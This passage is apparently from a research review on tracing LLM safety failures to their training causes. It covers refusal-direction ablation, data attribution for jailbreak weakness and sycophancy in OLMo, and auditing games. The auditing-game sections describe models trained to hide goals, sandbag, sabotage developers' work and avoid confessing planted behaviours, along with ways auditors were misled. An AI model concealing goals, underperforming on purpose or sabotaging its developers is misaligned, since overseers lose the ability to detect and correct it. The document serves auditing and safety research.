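A more basic objection is that the location may not be unique. Two researchers can find different components or directions whose removal has the same effect on refusal, and each can present theirs as the mechanism. Chang and colleagues found that some borrowed directions had a cosine of only about 0.5 with any of the directions they had calculated for the receiving model, yet removing them disabled refusal as fully as removing the model's own. Others had cosines above 0.9 but worked less well. The team concluded that removing a rotated direction can disable refusal even if it isn't the direction the receiving model normally uses.

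Because of redundancy, a head can contribute to refusal even if changing it alone does nothing. When Nguyen and colleagues adjusted one attention head in Gemma after SFT, the attack success rate hardly fell, perhaps because other heads compensated. Chowdhury and colleagues found that changing a feed-forward layer and a later group of heads each reduced harmful answers, but holding the heads at their original outputs didn't weaken the layer's effect. They identified two influential places but not how these were connected, and they don't claim to have found a unique circuit.

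An edit could also create behaviour the model would never produce by itself. For example, adding a large enough vector might trigger refusal by pushing the activations into a state that no real prompt causes. Researchers might then mistake this effect for the model's ordinary refusal mechanism.

One reply is that many useful claims don't need a unique explanation. If removing a direction reliably disables refusal, the direction influences refusal, even if other edits would do the same. The objection applies to the stronger claims that refusal happens only there or that protecting that place would be enough. Some competing explanations may also describe the same mechanism in different terms, as the rotated directions probably do.

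The better reply is to make the experiments harder to pass. Controls using random directions, shuffled prompts and edits at other layers rule out explanations that would fit almost any result. Keeping edits within the range that real prompts produce reduces the risk of artificial behaviour. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, adding half a standard deviation to the refusal signal left the pattern of successful jailbreaks almost unchanged (a correlation of 0.989), while adding two lowered the correlation to 0.869. Their exchanges between runs mostly used shifts of less than one standard deviation, so the exchanges more likely measured something the models ordinarily use. Other explanations may still be possible after these tests, but they would have to predict the same results on the same prompts.

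## Testing on open models and on models with a planted flaw

The experiments that best identify a training cause require changing the training, which outsiders can't do with a closed model, so they study other models instead. They can test causes directly in open models, though not in the closed model they want to understand. With models that have a planted flaw, they can measure how often investigators get the right answer, because the flaw is already known.

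### What each degree of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access from white-box access to internals such as weights and activations, and from "outside-the-box" access to code, data, documentation and other information about development. A slightly different division is more useful for questions about causes.

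| Access | What outsiders can do | Causal questions they can answer |
|---|---|---|
| API only | Vary the prompts and whatever settings the service exposes | Which features of a prompt or setting change the attack rate |
| Weights | Remove the serving layer, edit activations, fine-tune further | Which parts of the network carry out refusals, and what later training repairs or damages |
| Weights and intermediate checkpoints | Compare training stages, or branch off from one with their own data | When the failure appears, and whether different training after that point would prevent it |
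| The full pipeline, including data and code | Repeat a stage with one choice changed | Which choice caused the failure in that recipe |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access because it gives concrete evidence about the specific system they are auditing. An experiment on a fully open model can reveal much more about the causes of that model's behaviour, but the audited system's behaviour may have different causes.

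*DataDecide* (2025) introduced the collection that Chang and colleagues used, which lets researchers separate the effects of data from those of model size. The collection has 14 model sizes and more than 30,000 checkpoints, but its largest models have one billion parameters. Ai2's OLMo and Tülu 3 releases cover fewer training recipes but include larger models and the data for each stage of post-training.

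Labunets's warning that released checkpoints differ in several ways at once applies even when everything is public. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested 12 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. On one set of harmful requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, the final instruction-following model 3.9% and the final reasoning model 7.6%. These results don't show that reasoning training caused the difference between the two final models, because their branches also had different data and objectives. According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), the instruction-following model went through the reasoning model's SFT before getting more SFT of its own, so it had learned from reasoning examples too.

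The same study tested versions of OLMo 3 from the separate RL-Zero branch, which applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The unsafe rate was 39.0% for the base model, 10.3% for the version trained on instruction following, 35.1% for the one trained on mathematics and 55.7% for the one trained on general tasks. "Reinforcement learning" is therefore too broad a cause to be useful, since the rate ended up far below the base model's in one version and well above it in another.

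### Tracing a failure to its training data

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying et al., 2026) shows how much an investigation can find with full access to a model. The paper studies a different failure from jailbreaks, in which a model answers a factual question correctly but switches to a wrong answer when the user objects. OLMo 3 7B did this 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

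That comparison pointed to the DPO stage, so the team reran that stage with different parts of its data. In about half of the preference pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the better response and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the worse one. Training on those pairs alone gave a rate of 35%. When the team swapped the labels, so that the tiny model's responses counted as better, the rate fell to 0.6%.

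The larger model was itself 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one. To test whether this difference was responsible, Blank and colleagues trained 15 more models with other pairs of writers and predicted each model's sycophancy from

ln(s_better / s_worse)

where each s is the sycophancy rate of the model that wrote those responses. This is about 3.1 for the original pair and −3.1 with the labels swapped. It explained 76% of the variation between the trained models.

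Reading the data would probably not have revealed the cause. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious examples had little effect.

Researchers have traced failures to refuse in a similar way. In *In-the-Wild Model Organisms*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) describe a weakness in OLMo 2, which answered dangerous requests more often when they came with harmless formatting instructions. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports that this weakness grew sharply between the SFT and DPO checkpoints. Removing the preference examples most associated with the behaviour reduced it by 63%, and swapping their labels reduced it by 78%. The removal result is better evidence about the cause, because swapping labels also teaches the model to refuse, which could fix a weakness that came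 from elsewhere.

Goodfire also found that DPO made OLMo more willing to answer harmful requests presented as fiction or hypotheticals. Ai2 explains that Goodfire traced part of this to preference pairs in which the chosen response complied with the request and the rejected one discouraged it. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* reports that DPO on the public preference data for OLMo or Tülu 3 also made Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters less robust to certain harmful requests.

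Ai2 assembled both of those datasets, so several base models trained on them aren't independent evidence that DPO weakens refusals in general. ORPO, another form of preference optimisation, greatly lowered attack rates when Nguyen and colleagues trained models on safety examples, so the content of the pairs probably matters more than the use of pairs itself.

### When a finding applies to a closed model

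A finding about an open model applies to a closed one only if the closed model's training included the choice that caused the failure, so the cause needs a narrow description. "DPO makes models sycophantic" was true of OLMo 3 but not of Tülu 3, whose official version became slightly less sycophantic after DPO. When Blank and colleagues retrained Tülu 3 with responses from the two Qwen models used for OLMo 3, its sycophancy more than doubled. The narrower explanation, that sycophancy depends on which models wrote the responses, held for both.

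The amount of training matters as well as the data. In the seven fine-tuning runs where Schreiber and Goldstein found emergent misalignment, the model had on average learned 93% of the insecure-coding task by the last checkpoint before the misalignment appeared. Two developers could therefore train on the same data and get different results because one stopped earlier.

Model size also matters. The weakness to formatting instructions was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 than in the 7-billion-parameter version, but two sizes are too few to predict how strong it would be in a much larger model. Researchers also have to compare models behind the same serving layer, because a filter on only the closed model could make a correct explanation look wrong.

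Finally, the two models need to have the same failure, which equal attack success rates don't establish. In a hypothetical example, researchers send each model 100 harmful requests with a formatting instruction and 100 without one.

| Model | Attack rate with the instruction | Attack rate without it | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 55% | 5% | 30% |
| Closed | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Formatting instructions weaken the open model's refusals but not the closed model's, so an explanation of the effect in the open model doesn't carry over to the closed one. If the closed model's rates had also been 55% and 5%, that would have supported the explanation. Even then, other training choices could have produced the same pattern, and ruling them out would require access to the closed model's training.

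There seems to be no published case in which researchers established a training cause by retraining open models and then confirmed it in a closed one. Zou and colleagues showed that attacks developed on open models often work on closed models, but this doesn't confirm an explanation of why they work. A closed model's developer is in a much better position to confirm a cause. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding, from an investigation nobody outside the company could have run, that a dataset of business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. Anthropic used this finding to improve the training of Opus 4.8.

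### Auditing games

Even with good access, investigators can reach the wrong conclusion, and with a natural failure it may be impossible to tell whether they have. In an auditing game, one team trains a flaw into a model and another team, which doesn't know what the flaw is, tries to find it.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and others trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, pleasing the scoring models that guide reinforcement learning, and to conceal it. Four teams investigated the model. The three that had the weights and training data all found the goal. Their methods included searching the data, attacking the model with prompts, and using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can often interpret. The fourth team had only API access and did not find the goal. This suggests that access matters, though only one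 team worked without the weights and data. Because that team lacked both, we can't tell which would have helped more.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a repeat of this game with AI agents as the investigators. A single agent found the goal 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internals and for searching its training data were both key to winning. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so they might do worse on a new one.

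Investigators did much worse when the other team tried to fool them. In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), they had to identify which of five models were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests. The other team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model and given the honest models distracting quirks such as double negatives. After up to 160 hours of work with prompts and measurements of the models' internals, the investigators classified one model correctly. They missed a sandbagger and accused all three honest models. When they could also train the models, they got two right. Flipping a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average, but would get one or fewer right about 19% of the time.

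An audit of a closed model by its own developer went better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two benign versions. A human auditor working with an automated agent classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent alone exposed only one saboteur. Its roughly 2,100 transcripts included clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but it lost these examples when it averaged the scores and summarised the results.

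### What AuditBench found

Games with a handful of models can't show which tools work best, so for *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. They planted the behaviour in each model using either example conversations that demonstrated it or synthetic documents that described it. They then trained the model not to confess, using either SFT or KTO, a method that learns from responses marked good or bad. Combining the two planting methods with the two training methods gives four versions of each behaviour.

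The investigator, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses about the behaviour and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tools were black-box ones in which a second language model wrote many varied prompts.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with varied prompts | 58.0% |
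| Having the model write the user's next message, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the model's reply, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Adding an "honesty" direction to the activations | 22.3% |

The same three black-box tools gave no improvement when the agent had to write the prompts itself, so the variety of the prompts seems to have made the difference. Calling these tools "black-box" is also generous, because many commercial chat services don't let users continue raw text or write the start of a reply. An outsider with ordinary API access may therefore be closer to the 35.5%.

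Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and been trained with SFT to hide it. They made almost no difference when the behaviour came from example conversations, and lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models trained with KTO.

Results varied widely between behaviours, which the averages don't show. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent found this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with sparse autoencoders. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. No internal tool helped the agent find this behaviour. When the agent had the model write users' messages, the model invented users from Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

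A tool can also give the agent the right evidence without leading it to the right answer. Sparse autoencoders found features about programming problems in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent kept asking the model generic questions. The internal tools' low scores may therefore partly reflect a weak agent, and the tools might rank differently with a more capable one.

### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

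Results on planted flaws are useful only if natural flaws are about as hard to find, and they may be harder. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models before and after training on a single topic. Even on unrelated text, the difference in activations revealed the topic. An agent given this difference was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as agents limited to prompts, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. Ordinary post-training covers many topics and may leave no such trace.

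To test how much the planting method matters, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training until nearly all the models with a given quirk showed it about equally often. One internal tool led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time on average. This fell to 16.3% for models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model with it, and to 10.8% when the team had worked the quirk into the model's original preference data, which is closer to how a natural flaw might arise. The ranking of the methods often changed with the quirk or base model, so no single correction can turn a score on planted flaws into an estimate for natural ones.

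Planted flaws can also be harder to find. AuditBench and the sandbagging game used models trained to conceal their weaknesses, and developers don't normally train models to do this. Taylor and colleagues note that a model trained directly to underperform needn't reason about it, so investigators lose the chance to read its plan in its chain of thought. Such reasoning can be a very valuable clue, as Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism*. They planted demographic biases in 163 medical models, and black-box investigators did best on the models that most often mentioned the bias in their reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). The paper also reports that some publicly released models with planted flaws had lost general abilities. One could no longer explain its decisions at all, which makes it unrealistically hard to investigate by asking questions.

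Natural flaws also differ from one another. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* tested methods that could find the responsible examples in a planted mixture, but on most natural behaviours of OLMo 3, removing the examples those methods chose worked no better than removing random ones. Refusal was an exception, and Xiao and Aranguri also had considerable success with a natural failure to refuse. Sycophancy, by contrast, was spread so thinly through the data that the same kind of filtering hardly affected it. A method's record on planted flaws is probably most relevant to natural failures that come from a small, distinctive part of the data.

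### Finding a behaviour or finding its cause

After a successful black-box attack, researchers already know that the model answers harmful requests, and they want to know which training choice made it do so. Most of these tests don't measure whether an investigator can identify that choice. AuditBench scores a guess about what the model does, so an investigator could score 100% without identifying any training choice. In the two games about sandbagging and sabotage, the task is to identify which models are doing it.

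A few studies do test the search for a training cause. They plant the cause because, as *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) explains, the true cause isn't known in real corpora. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward some of a small model's early responses, which strengthened its habit of answering one nonsense word with another. In a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without the rewarded responses had lowered the rate of the habit by 15 to 35 percentage points, while leaving out the same number of random responses had changed nothing. Retraining could therefore confirm that the rewarded responses had strengthened the habit.

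Finding those responses without being told was much harder. Standard methods compare the change each response makes to the weights with the change that would produce the habit. Around 40% of their top choices were correct, against 9% for guessing, but ranking the training steps by the size of the change alone, with no information about the habit, did about as well. Both approaches mostly separated steps that changed the model from steps that didn't, and neither did better than chance among the steps that changed it.

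Predicting a behaviour from the data is difficult for people too. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues searched for ordinary-looking datasets with unexpected side effects, and asked machine-learning researchers to predict the effects of 64 of them. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%, and a leading language model was right in 86%. Someone with only attack results is in a worse position, because they have to work backwards from the behaviour to data they can't see.

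Nobody seems to have run the corresponding test for black-box attacks. Researchers could give 20 models the same weakness to jailbreaks, using the pretraining text for five models, the refusal examples for five, the preference pairs for five and the system prompt for five. They would match the models' attack success rates, as Szablewski and colleagues matched their quirks. Investigators would then attack the models and name the cause for each. Random guessing would get about five right and would get ten or more right only about 1.4% of the time, so a score of ten would be good evidence that attack results contain some information about causes. A second group with access to the weights could show how much that access helps.
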